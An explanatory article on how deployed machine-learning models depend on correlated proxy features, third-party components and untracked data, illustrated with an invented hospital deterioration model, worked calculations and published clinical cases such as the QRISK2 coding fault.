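# Feature correlations, third-party components and hidden dependencies in deployed AI models

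## What a deployed model depends on

A machine-learning model is a program that uses numbers learned from examples to turn inputs into predictions. In *training*, an algorithm adjusts these numbers until the predictions fit the known outcomes of past cases well. In *deployment*, an organisation uses the trained model on new cases, and people or other software act on the output.

A model's input variables are called *features*. A model that predicts loan repayment might use the borrower's income, postcode and bank account age. Training favours features that have a *correlation* with the outcome, meaning that knowing one helps to guess the other, but it does not establish why they are correlated. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.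 This was a *spurious correlation*, one that holds in the training data but may not hold in use. A difference between the training data and the data in use is called *distribution shift*, and a good average score is little evidence that a model will work well under it. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, whose group found that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6 to 75 percent of the data in a new setting.

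A deployed model also needs supporting software and services. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, imagines a start-up that sells automatic transcripts. Its founders have an excellent speech model, but they spend their days on upload queues, payment providers and a software library that nobody has dared to update for almost a year. A *dependency* is anything outside the model's own code that can alter the model's behaviour if it changes. A *third-party component* is a dependency that another organisation controls. It can be data, software, a service, or a model that someone else trained. A *hidden dependency* is one that the people responsible for the system have not recorded or do not know about. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) traces hidden dependencies to fast-moving teams that reuse AI components without registering them.

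### An invented hospital

Staff at a hypothetical hospital use a model that flags, every hour, which patients are likely to deteriorate in the next twelve hours. The model has six dependencies.

| Part | What it supplies | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside monitor | Blood oxygen level, a direct measurement of severity | The hospital and the monitor's manufacturer |
| Order record | Whether a doctor has ordered a blood lactate test | The doctors, by changing their habits |
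| Laboratory feed | Results of routine blood tests | An outside laboratory |
| Hosted language model | A short summary of the nurses' notes | The company that runs the model |
| Pretrained weights | The learned numbers of a small model that turns the summary into features | Whoever uploaded them to a public hub, a website for sharing models |
| Open-source libraries | Code that reads the tables and runs the model | Volunteers and companies elsewhere |

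Doctors order a lactate test when they already suspect something serious, so the order record tracks the severity of a patient's illness without causing it. This makes the record a *proxy feature*.

Real systems come close to this example. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis warning system that went live in two emergency departments in San Diego in May 2024. It scores laboratory results and vital signs, and when the score falls in an uncertain middle band, a language model searches the clinical notes for symptoms. Over six weeks of live use, 58.2% of its positive predictions were correct, compared with 25.1% for the same model without the notes. The San Diego team ran an open model in its own cloud environment, whereas the invented hospital rents its model from a provider and so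 depends on one more outside party.

The proxy is realistic too. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, used records of 63,285 intensive-care admissions to predict death or cardiac arrest. Nurses recorded heart rate an average of 37.5 times for patients who went on to deteriorate and 24.7 times for the others. A model using only how often nurses recorded observations scored 0.19 on the F-measure, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases caught. A standard score based on vital signs reached 0.16, and the two together reached 0.25. Including staff behaviour can therefore improve predictions, but it also means that a new charting policy can change them even when the patients' condition hasn't changed.

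### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by the Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues, gives the best-known account of why such changes spread. It argues that machine-learning systems mix their signals together, so adding or removing a feature, or changing the distribution of one, can alter the importance or use of all the rest. The engineers called this *entanglement* and Summarized it as the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which they also applied to the training algorithm's settings and the selection of data.

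A small calculation shows the mechanism. Take just two of the hospital's features and pretend, for the sake of the arithmetic, that both are numbers. Let *s* be the patient's true severity, with mean 0 and variance 1. The oxygen reading is *s* plus a random error of variance *a*; the order record is *s* plus an independent error of variance *b*. The weighted sum of the two that predicts *s* with the smallest mean squared error has these weights:

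- oxygen: (1/*a*) / (1 + 1/*a* + 1/*b*)
- test order: (1/*b*) / (1 + 1/*a* + 1/*b*)

Suppose *a* is 0.25 and *b* is 1. The hospital then buys cheaper monitors, and *a* rises to 1 even though nothing about the doctors has changed.

| | Weight on oxygen | Weight on test order | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitors | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| New monitors, model left alone | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
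| New monitors, model retrained | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The model's error triples if the hospital leaves it unchanged. Retraining recovers part of the lost accuracy but doubles the weight the model puts on the doctors' habits. A purchasing decision about monitors has therefore made the retrained model more sensitive to a change in ordering policy, and nobody in purchasing or on the ward had reason to expect that.

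Taken literally, the principle is too strong. In a linear model with uncorrelated features, changing one feature would leave the other weights unchanged. Sculley and colleagues anticipate this objection, writing that "No inputs are ever really independent." This is nearly true of features chosen because they all predict the same thing. Their paper draws on experience at Google and does not measure how large the effect is in a given system. One remedy they consider is to train separate models and combine their outputs. Such combinations work well when the models make different mistakes, so improving one model can make the whole worse if its remaining mistakes now coincide with those of the others.

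Builders of systems based on language models have since encountered the reverse of the principle. When the provider updates the model, the system behaves differently even though the team hasn't changed its code, prompts or tools. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build programming agents for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* and named this effect "change nothing, change everything". One interviewee pointed out that the system's behavior can also improve. Even then, workarounds for the old model's weaknesses may start to get in the way.

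### Why no compiler lists the data

Software tools track the dependencies of ordinary code automatically. A compiler translates source code into a program, and a linker joins that program to the libraries it calls. Every call names a function, so if the function is missing, the build stops with an error that identifies it. In languages without this stage, a missing library still causes an error as soon as the program tries to load it.

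These tools cannot trace dependencies on data. One line of the invented hospital's code reads a column called "creatinine", a blood test of kidney function. The line contains no reference to the outside laboratory, its analyser, the unit of measurement or the interface that copies the results across. As long as the column exists and holds numbers, the code is correct. Sculley and colleagues concluded that without tools like compilers and linkers for data, teams find it far too easy to build long chains of data dependencies that are hard to untangle.

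A deeper obstacle, which better record-keeping would not remove, is that learned components lack a complete specification. A conventional function can come with a description of what it must do, which a tester can check it against. Kästner contrasts a function that computes tax deductions, which can point to the tax code, with one that transcribes audio, for which one can write little more than that it should return the spoken text. For a learned component, as the National Academies put it, the data are the specification, and they are always incomplete. A complete list of the hospital's data sources would therefore not show which changes to them matter.

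Sculley and colleagues described a tool at Google that lets engineers annotate data sources and features, then automatically checks that every dependency is annotated. Today a team can combine DVC, which ties each version of the code to the exact contents of its data files, with MLflow, which logs the settings and results of every training run. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this pairing, with a monitoring layer on top, as common practice that yields full *lineage*, the record of where data came from and what happened to them. "Full" seems too strong, because DVC would register that the laboratory's file had changed but not that the laboratory had bought a new analyser. For work that passes through several libraries, *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) states that "no good lineage options exist".

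The nearest thing to a compiler for data is a research tool from *Are We Lost in the Woods?* (2026), which reads a machine-learning script without running it and draws a graph of every processing step, from loading a file to the classifier. The graph shows nothing that happened to the data before the file was loaded. All of these tools, like the bills of materials (formal component lists) that some organisations now keep, are optional, whereas developers have to use a compiler to produce a program.

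### From a change to a harm

Suppose that the invented hospital's laboratory feed goes wrong.

1. Something changes. After a software update at the laboratory, the interface repeats a patient's previous result whenever a new one is late.
2. The output stays well formed. Each repeated value is a genuine result for the right patient, and the model returns a risk of 0.12, a number like any other.
3. Someone acts on it. The night team has time for five patients and visits the five with the highest scores.
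4. The harm appears later or elsewhere. A sixth patient collapses the next evening on another ward, and the log shows a low score and no error.

A similar problem in British general practice took about seven years to surface. QRISK2, an algorithm developed by the firm ClinRisk, estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease. Another firm, TPP, built it into SystmOne, its record system for doctors' practices. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*, some clinical codes were missing from the tool, and TPP made further errors in translating QRISK2's codes into the scheme SystmOne used. The calculator still produced scores, and TPP did not find the fault until April 2016. A letter to doctors on the website of the trade magazine Pulse warned that scores since 2009 might be inaccurate. The letter also said that the error did not affect the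 score if a doctor cleared the form and typed in the patient's details by hand, which means the fault lay in how data reached the algorithm rather than in the algorithm itself.

The harm appears to have been modest. The medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), found that scores might have been too high or too low and judged the overall risk to patients low. TPP expected that only a "handful" of patients had crossed a treatment threshold because of the error. The case shows how long such a fault can last more clearly than how much damage it can do. Much of the burden fell on practices that had no part in the mistake. NHS England (2017) set a contribution of £6.50 per affected patient towards their extra work, or about £1.75 million if all 270,000 qualified.

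The distance between cause and harm also means that few people can see both. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that when several organisations supply a system, effects compound from one component to the next and no single party has complete knowledge or control. In the invented hospital, the ward staff know about the collapse but have never heard of the laboratory's update, and the laboratory staff have never heard of the model.

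### Errors and plausible wrong answers

If the laboratory feed had stopped, the screen would have gone blank and someone would have telephoned. A *visible failure* like this produces an error, a crash or a missing result, whereas a *silent failure* produces a plausible wrong answer. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in services that pass requests to language models, separates the two by whether ordinary monitoring detects them. Visible failures show up as error codes, crashes or timeouts. Silent ones return the code for success and pass every health check, although the service may have dropped part of the conversation or substituted a cheaper model. The libraries that run neural networks can also fail silently. According to *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), a silent bug in these libraries may cause a wrong output or a faulty training step without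 raising any error.

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes how a software update to X-ray units changed the results of a commercial breast-screening AI that had not itself changed. Researchers ran the AI on three years of mammograms from north-east Scotland, a period in which four of the five X-ray units received the update. The AI would have recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women each month for further tests before the update, and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. The human readers' performance did not suffer. Each component was working as designed, and the researchers found the cause only after they noticed sudden jumps in the recall rate and checked the technical headers of the images. The study was retrospective, so no woman was recalled unnecessarily because of the change. It covers one product at one centre, but a later trial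 of Google's system at 12 British sites, reported in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, also encountered a distribution shift, and the recall threshold had to be reset.

The Scottish shift was easier to detect because it pushed the scores up. A clinic that suddenly recalls three times as many women will notice within weeks. If the update had pushed the scores down, the clinic would have looked quieter and more efficient. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a general pattern in which false alarms usually generate reviews and case files, while missed cases leave nothing to distinguish them from correct all-clears. Even false alarms can go untraced where the people affected have no practical way to appeal.

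A system can fail silently even when part of it has registered the problem. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines 22 incidents in one working language-model agent system and counts at least 28 occasions on which an error signal never reached a human in a usable form. New cases of this kind kept appearing at a roughly constant rate as the defences grew. This is only one system, but it suggests that some silent failures come from problems in delivering error signals, which are easier to fix than problems in detecting errors.

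Nobody can say with much confidence how common silent failures are. *FailureAtlas* argues that issue trackers and incident reports under-count them because people report what monitoring catches. That is very likely true, so a tally of known incidents can only give a lower bound.

All the changes so far altered the model's behaviour by accident. The laboratory installed its update on purpose but didn't mean to affect the warnings. Somebody could also alter the output deliberately, for instance by uploading doctored weights to the public hub. The National Academies treat such attacks as a separate risk from distribution shift, and note that stickers on real objects can fool vision systems. The difference matters most for testing. A broad enough set of checks at the hospital has a fair chance of catching an accidental change, because nobody designed the change to pass them. An attacker who knows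 the checks can pick a change that passes them all.

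## How models come to rely on correlated inputs, and what happens when the correlation breaks

Any feature that helps a model predict past outcomes gains weight in training, whether or not its connection with the outcome will last. In hospital records, some of the most helpful features describe what the staff did. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 common laboratory tests at two large Boston hospitals. For 233 of them, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests where they compared the two, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

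Hospital staff collect most blood samples early in the morning so that the results are ready for the ward round, as *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains. A sample taken at another hour often means that someone was worried about the patient. The number of tests is informative too. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied the records of 10,000 people who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' standard health scale, who are severely ill, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1.

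### Two features and a change of policy

Another version of the invented hospital example uses the same two features, but the doctors judge severity well enough that their test orders track it more closely than the bedside monitors do. Severity, now written *c*, still has mean 0 and variance 1, and the model still predicts it. The oxygen reading *x*₁ is *c* plus noise of variance 0.5, and the order record *x*₂ is *c* plus independent noise of variance 0.25.

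A linear model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Setting the derivatives of the mean squared error to zero gives two equations for the best weights:

- 1.5*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1
- *w*₁ + 1.25*w*₂ = 1

Here 1.5 and 1.25 are the variances of the two features. The covariance between them is 1, as is the covariance of each with *c*. The solution is *w*₁ = 2/7 and *w*₂ = 4/7. The prediction misses by *c*/7, minus 2/7 of the first feature's noise and 4/7 of the second's, so the mean squared error is 1/49 + 2/49 + 4/49 = 1/7, or 0.143. With the oxygen reading alone, the best weight is 2/3 and the error is 1/3. Adding the order record cuts the error by more than half, so a team that judges by past data has good reason to include it.

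Suppose the hospital starts ordering the tests on a rota, regardless of the patient's condition. The order record becomes independent of *c*, but its mean and its variance of 1.25 stay the same, so checking them would not reveal the change. The prediction misses by 5/7 of *c*, minus 2/7 of the oxygen noise and 4/7 of the order record. The error is 25/49 + 2/49 + 20/49 = 47/49, or 0.959. Predicting the average severity for every patient would give an error of 1, so the model is only slightly better than that, even though the oxygen readings are as accurate as before.

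A real policy change would more often weaken the link than remove it. If the order record becomes *r* times *c* plus noise, again with a total variance of 1.25, the error is (47 − 40*r*)/49. Once *r* falls from 1 to about 0.77, the model is no better than one that uses oxygen alone. If *r* falls below −0.05, the model does worse than guessing the average severity.

Neither feature causes the illness. Severity affects both, blood oxygen through the patient's body and the order record through a policy that a committee can rewrite. The old data does not show this difference.

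### What ridge and lasso penalties do

Practitioners with many features usually add a penalty to the error to keep the weights small. A *ridge* penalty is λ(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) and a *lasso* penalty is λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂|), where λ sets the penalty's strength. The two penalties treat correlated features differently.

Ridge regression spreads the weight more evenly between the two inputs. In the example, it adds λ to each variance in the two equations, so the ratio *w*₂/*w*₁ becomes (0.5 + λ)/(0.25 + λ), which falls from 2 towards 1 as λ grows.

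Lasso can set a weight to exactly zero. Practitioners normally rescale the features to equal variance first. The oxygen weight then reaches zero at a λ of about 1.21, and the order record's weight reaches zero at about 1.79. Between those values, lasso drops the direct measurement and keeps the proxy, because the proxy has less noise. A team might then refit the model on the proxy alone.

| Model | Weight on oxygen | Weight on test order | Error, old policy | Error, new policy |
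|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.143 | 0.959 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.175 | 0.735 |
| Lasso selection, then refit | 0 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 1.800 |
| Oxygen only | 0.67 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Ridge appears protective here, but this is partly luck, since it shifted the balance away from the proxy only because the proxy started with the larger weight. If the noise variances were 0.25 for oxygen and 1 for the order record, the same ridge penalty would raise the weight on the order record from 0.17 to 0.22. Neither penalty uses information about which correlation will last.

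### Models that score the same and behave differently

Suppose the order record appears in two identical columns, one from the ward's system and one from the billing system. Any division of the 4/7 weight between them gives the same predictions. Ridge divides it evenly. The lasso penalty is the same for every division in which neither weight is negative, so the division it produces depends on details of the fitting software.

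Then the billing system changes, and its copy becomes unrelated to severity. A model that put all the weight on the ward's copy still has an error of 0.143, compared with 0.347 for a model that split the weight evenly and 0.959 for one that relied on the billing copy. No test on *held-out data*, meaning old records set aside from training, could have distinguished the three models.

This problem is usually called *underspecification*, a name given by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which of them it returns is more or less arbitrary, and they may behave very differently once conditions change. To detect this, the team trained the same model several times, changing only the *random seed*, the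 number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training.

One of their tests used a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the final training stage, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. There were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the team estimated that sampling noise alone would rarely produce such a large difference in variation (p = 0.007). Two of the versions gave similarly reliable probabilities on all four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one.

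Another test, directly relevant to the invented hospital, used a model that predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose this condition from creatinine. Most patients have it measured in a routine morning panel, while sicker patients have extra samples taken at other hours. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, whose scores on ordinary held-out data ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6 on a 100-point scale. They then altered the test records by shifting the time of day and by deleting blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other.

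Part of the general fall in accuracy after these alterations could be because kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests held some real information about the patients. But that does not explain why near-identical models disagreed about which patients were affected.

The models date from 2020, and far larger ones have since replaced many of them. Size alone may not solve the problem, because an image classifier pretrained on a very large dataset also varied more from seed to seed on blurred or pixelated pictures than on clean ones.

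### Shortcuts in medical models

When a model relies on a spurious correlation instead of the signal its builders intended, researchers call this *shortcut learning*. Sometimes, as with the retinal cameras, the training data don't determine which signal the model will use. In other cases, the shortcut improves predictions on the training data because it carries information that the legitimate features lack. D'Amour and colleagues call this second case a *structural* failure, and expect every well-trained version of a model to share it.

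One skin-cancer classifier relied on surgical ink. Dermatologists draw on the skin around lesions that worry them, and their judgement may rest on things the photograph does not show. The most accurate model on such photographs must therefore use the ink. But when a clinic uses the model to help a doctor decide, the doctor has not yet drawn anything, so the model has no ink to rely on.

In the best-known case, Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. The records were accurate, but asthmatic patients had survived more often because hospitals treated them more intensively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk, so using the model would itself have broken the correlation.

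If pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another, a model that detects it in chest X-rays can improve its score by working out where each image came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well models carried over from one hospital system to another. According to Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, those models tended to use hospital-specific details such as the markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray. This shortcut can still improve a model's score on held-out images if they come from the same mix of hospitals as the training images.

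#### The same shortcuts in multimodal models

Janizek and colleagues looked for this kind of reliance in *multimodal* models, which take text and images as input and answer in text. They asked OpenFlamingo, a small open model, whether photographed skin lesions were malignant, and ranked thousands of visual concepts by their influence on the answer. Two concepts near the top, which software had labelled "tattoo" and "purpura", turned out to correspond to blue and purple ink.

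A ranking like this can mislead, so the team checked it directly by drawing ink marks on generated pictures of plain skin. The predicted probability of malignancy rose. Ink affected the prediction for both light and dark skin when the prompt contained only the question, but only for dark skin when the prompt also included a few worked examples. The researchers suggest that the example images may have contained different amounts of ink for each skin type. Rewriting the prompt alone could therefore change which shortcuts a system uses, and for which patients.

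When the same model family was used to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, it responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These are signs that a doctor already believed the patient was ill, much like the order record at the invented hospital. Janizek and colleagues could not apply the method to commercial models because it needs access to a model's internal calculations, so it is still unclear how far the newest commercial models rely on similar cues.

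### Sentence structure as a shortcut

Text contains less obvious correlations. Questions about geography tend to follow certain sentence patterns and questions about films follow others, so a language model can learn to guess the subject from the grammar. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* by controlling the correlation. They further trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 factual statements. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, defined as a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was neutral, along the lines of "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that it gave no hint of the subject.

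The models supplied the right fact 92% to 94% of the time when a test prompt used the pattern that belonged to its subject, but only 40% to 51% of the time when the same facts were tested with a pattern from another subject. They also scored 90% to 93% when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the familiar pattern, which suggests that structure could outweigh meaning. This effect had a limit, since accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% on prompts made of random words in the right grammatical order. Larger models handled rewordings within a subject better, but the largest model's accuracy dropped the most when the pattern came from another subject.

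The experiment shows that language models can learn this correlation. It is weaker evidence of how strongly ordinary text teaches it, because the researchers made the link between pattern and subject perfect. To study that, they tested finished models on tasks from a public collection of training instructions. When classifying the sentiment of tweets, with prompts reworded using synonyms, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 85% on familiar patterns to 48% on unfamiliar ones. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, fell from 69% to 36%. Llama-4-Maverick, an open model from Meta, scored 33% on both.

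These figures deserve more caution. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama speculative, because nobody outside the companies can confirm that the models trained on that collection. The selection of patterns is also a problem, because for the finished models a pattern counted as "familiar" if the model had already answered correctly with it and "unfamiliar" if it had failed. A model will usually do worse on a light rewording of a prompt it got wrong than on a rewording of one it got right, whatever caused the original mistake. Some of the drop would therefore appear in any model that is sensitive to wording. The team did not test models that reason step by step before answering, which are now the norm among the leading systems. The findings still matter for safety, because reliance on sentence structure can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

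Chance also affects how much a language model relies on a shortcut, as it does with retinal images. D'Amour's team trained 100 versions of a sentence-comparison model from different seeds, and all had similar accuracy scores, between 0.87 and 0.90. But the versions differed in how closely their treatment of men and women in various jobs matched the actual share of women in those jobs, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7. Accuracy barely depended on the stereotype, so a team could in principle have picked a less stereotyped version that was almost as accurate.

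### Whether to drop the proxy

The most direct remedy is to leave out any feature that might not last. At the invented hospital, this raises the error from 1/7 to 1/3 for as long as the old ordering policy holds. The extra error can be worth accepting, depending on how long a break would go unnoticed. Judged only on average error, the model with both features is better as long as the old policy is no longer in force for less than 7/30, or about 23%, of the model's working life. A hospital that would notice the change within a month and retrain should probably keep the proxy, but one where a fault could run for seven years, as it did in SystmOne, probably should not. The average also doesn't show that all the large errors would fall on patients treated during the break.

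Removing a proxy does not always reduce accuracy. When D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney-injury model, its score on ordinary held-out data stayed the same in a preliminary test. A model can do without a proxy if the remaining features contain the same information, but not every proxy is redundant. Some carry extra information, such as a doctor's impression of a patient at the bedside, which is lost when the proxy is removed. Much of the disagreement over remedies stems from this difference.

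Deleting a column may not remove the proxy either. A creatinine value exists only if somebody ordered the test, so the gaps in a table reveal which tests were ordered even without a record of the orders. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports that a model for cancer patients could still partly recover which tests doctors had ordered, even after a separate model filled in the missing laboratory values.

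### Training for what stays the same

Another approach uses data from several settings to find which correlations hold in all of them. *Invariant risk minimisation*, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, accepts a combination of features only if the same final predictor is best in every setting. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) presents it as a principled answer to distribution shift. Fokoué argues that any predictor that uses spurious features must fail in some setting, and that invariant training finds the causal features if the training settings are diverse enough.

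Invariant training can reject a correlation only if the training data include a place where the correlation has already changed. Suppose the order record at a second hospital has no relation to severity. The best weights for oxygen and the order record are 2/7 and 4/7 at the original hospital but 2/3 and 0 at the new one, so no single pair is best at both. If the model uses only oxygen, the best weight is 2/3 at both hospitals, and invariant training selects that model. If both hospitals follow the same ordering policy, however, 2/7 and 4/7 are the best weights at both, and the model continues to use the order record.

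Even then, oxygen alone wins only narrowly. A blend with weights of 0.50 on oxygen and 0.32 on the order record also passes the test, because scaling it up or down would not reduce its error at either hospital. The blend's total error over the two hospitals is 0.684, against 0.667 for oxygen alone. If a third hospital that follows the old policy were added, the blend would have the lower total error. Ruling out the blend would require a hospital where the spread of the order record differs as well.

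Results on real patients have been mixed. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, compared many training methods on an international registry of acute coronary patients. In the age and gender group where each model was least accurate, ordinary training reached 93.3% accuracy and invariant risk minimisation 89.9%. The invariant model was also slightly less accurate on average. The comparison withheld group labels from the methods, which disadvantages a technique that depends on knowing where the settings differ, but hospitals often lack such labels too.

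Methods that protect named groups of patients have a related weakness. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that when the list of groups is incomplete, there is always some group whose omission either leaves the method with no advantage over ordinary training on the method's own objective or allows a solution that treats the omitted group worse. The proof does not imply that every omitted group suffers. Their own method, which needs no list, finds the cases where a trained model gave little probability to the correct answer, then applies a small correction aimed at what those cases have in common. It raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 0.9 percentage points on the coronary registry and by 6.1 points on a set of intensive-care records.

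*Adversarial training* can increase or reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. It adds small changes to the training examples, chosen to mislead the model, so that the finished model resists deliberate manipulation. Earlier research had found that this could increase reliance on spurious features. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed simple models on artificial data and found that one common form of the technique reduced this reliance when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, it helped only if the intended feature was easy to learn. Hardening a model against attackers therefore does not necessarily make it safer against a change of hospital policy.

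### Generative classifiers

The most encouraging results come from changing what the model learns to predict. An ordinary, or *discriminative*, classifier learns the probability of a label given the input. Once a shortcut lets it label most training examples correctly and confidently, those examples barely change its weights. A *generative* classifier instead learns the probability of the whole input given each label. It classifies a new case by finding the label that makes the input most probable, adjusting for how common each label is. Because it has to account for every part of the input, it must keep learning other features after it has learned the shortcut.

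*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares the two approaches on five standard tests of distribution shift. Waterbirds shows birds against mismatched backgrounds. CelebA tests the classification of hair colour, which correlates with gender in the training photographs. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from a hospital absent from training, FMoW has satellite images from other years and regions, and CivilComments has online comments to classify by toxicity. The researchers trained all the models from scratch and tuned them without using any knowledge of the shift.

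| Benchmark | Usual test: ordinary | Usual test: generative | Under shift: ordinary | Under shift: best other remedy | Under shift: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

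The figures are percentages of correct answers. "Under shift" means accuracy on the worst-served group, at the new hospital or, for FMoW, on the worst-served region in later images. The "other remedies" are three discriminative methods that emphasize difficult or under-represented examples.

The generative classifiers did best under shift on all five tests. Their lead over the nearest rival ranged from 46.5 points on Waterbirds to half a point on CelebA. On CivilComments the improvement came with a loss of almost 11 points on the usual test, which many operators would refuse to accept.

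On the image tests, the generative models were also much larger than the standard discriminative one, with 395 million parameters against 26 million. Li and colleagues tested larger discriminative models to see whether size explained the result, but these did no better. A more controlled comparison, on CivilComments, used the same architecture for both approaches. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the discriminative version got 35.7% right and the generative version 61.4%. Training the discriminative model to predict the text too made no difference, so the benefit seems to come from predicting the input separately for each label.

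To find out when the approach works, the researchers used artificial data with one reliable feature, one spurious feature and many features of pure noise. They compared two classical linear methods, one generative and one discriminative. When the reliable feature varied little within each class (a standard deviation of 0.15), the generative method ignored the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples, while the discriminative method still gave it substantial weight after hundreds. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, the generative method did worse both on familiar data and under shift. It favours whichever feature agrees most consistently with the label, which helps only if that feature's link to the label persists.

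At the invented hospital, the more consistent input is the order record, which has half the noise variance of the oxygen reading, and it is the wrong one to rely on. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a generative model fitted perfectly to the old records predicts severity with a weight of 2/7 on the oxygen reading and 4/7 on the order record, the same weights as ordinary regression. Generative classifiers are also slow to run, because they must evaluate the input once for every possible label, and the image versions repeat this many times. Li and colleagues say that running them, especially the image versions, currently takes an impractical amount of computation.

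## Measuring which inputs a trained model relies on

A hospital that receives a finished model cannot control how its makers trained it, but the staff can still test which inputs the model depends on. Two common tests sound similar but give very different numbers.

*Permutation importance* shuffles one feature's column, so that each patient gets another patient's value, and records how much the model's error rises. The model stays the same. *Leave-one-feature-out retraining* deletes the column, trains a new model on the remaining features and compares the two models' errors.

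The model from the previous section predicts severity with a weight of 2/7 on the oxygen reading and 4/7 on the order record, and its mean squared error is 1/7. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove how much each test raises the error of a linear model fitted by least squares. Shuffling a feature raises it by 2*w*²*V*, where *w* is the feature's weight and *V* its variance. Deleting the feature and retraining raises it by about *w*²*R*, where *R* is the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. The order record has *V* = 1.25 and *R* = 1.25 − 1/1.5 = 7/12, so the increase is 40/49 for shuffling and 4/21 for deleting and retraining.

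| Input disturbed | Rise in error: shuffle, same model | Rise in error: delete and retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen reading | 12/49 (0.245) | 2/35 (0.057) |
| Order record | 40/49 (0.816) | 4/21 (0.190) |
| Both together | 12/7 (1.714) | 6/7 (0.857) |

The increase in error from shuffling the order record measures how much worse the deployed model would perform if the record stopped tracking the patients. Shuffling brings the total error to 0.959, the same as when the hospital started ordering tests on a rota. The increase from retraining without the record reflects the information that only the record carries. It is much smaller because a new model, unlike the deployed one, can shift weight to the oxygen reading.

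A hospital needs the retraining figure to decide whether to keep paying for a data feed, and the shuffling figure to decide how closely to watch a feed it already uses. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) makes the same distinction, recommending the retraining measure for decisions about acquiring data and treating permutation, or shuffling, as a measure of one fitted model's reliance. Retraining used to require more computation than shuffling, but the *tabular foundation models* studied in the paper reduce that computation. These pretrained models read a table of past cases and predict new ones without adjusting their weights, so leaving out a feature only means leaving its column out of the table.

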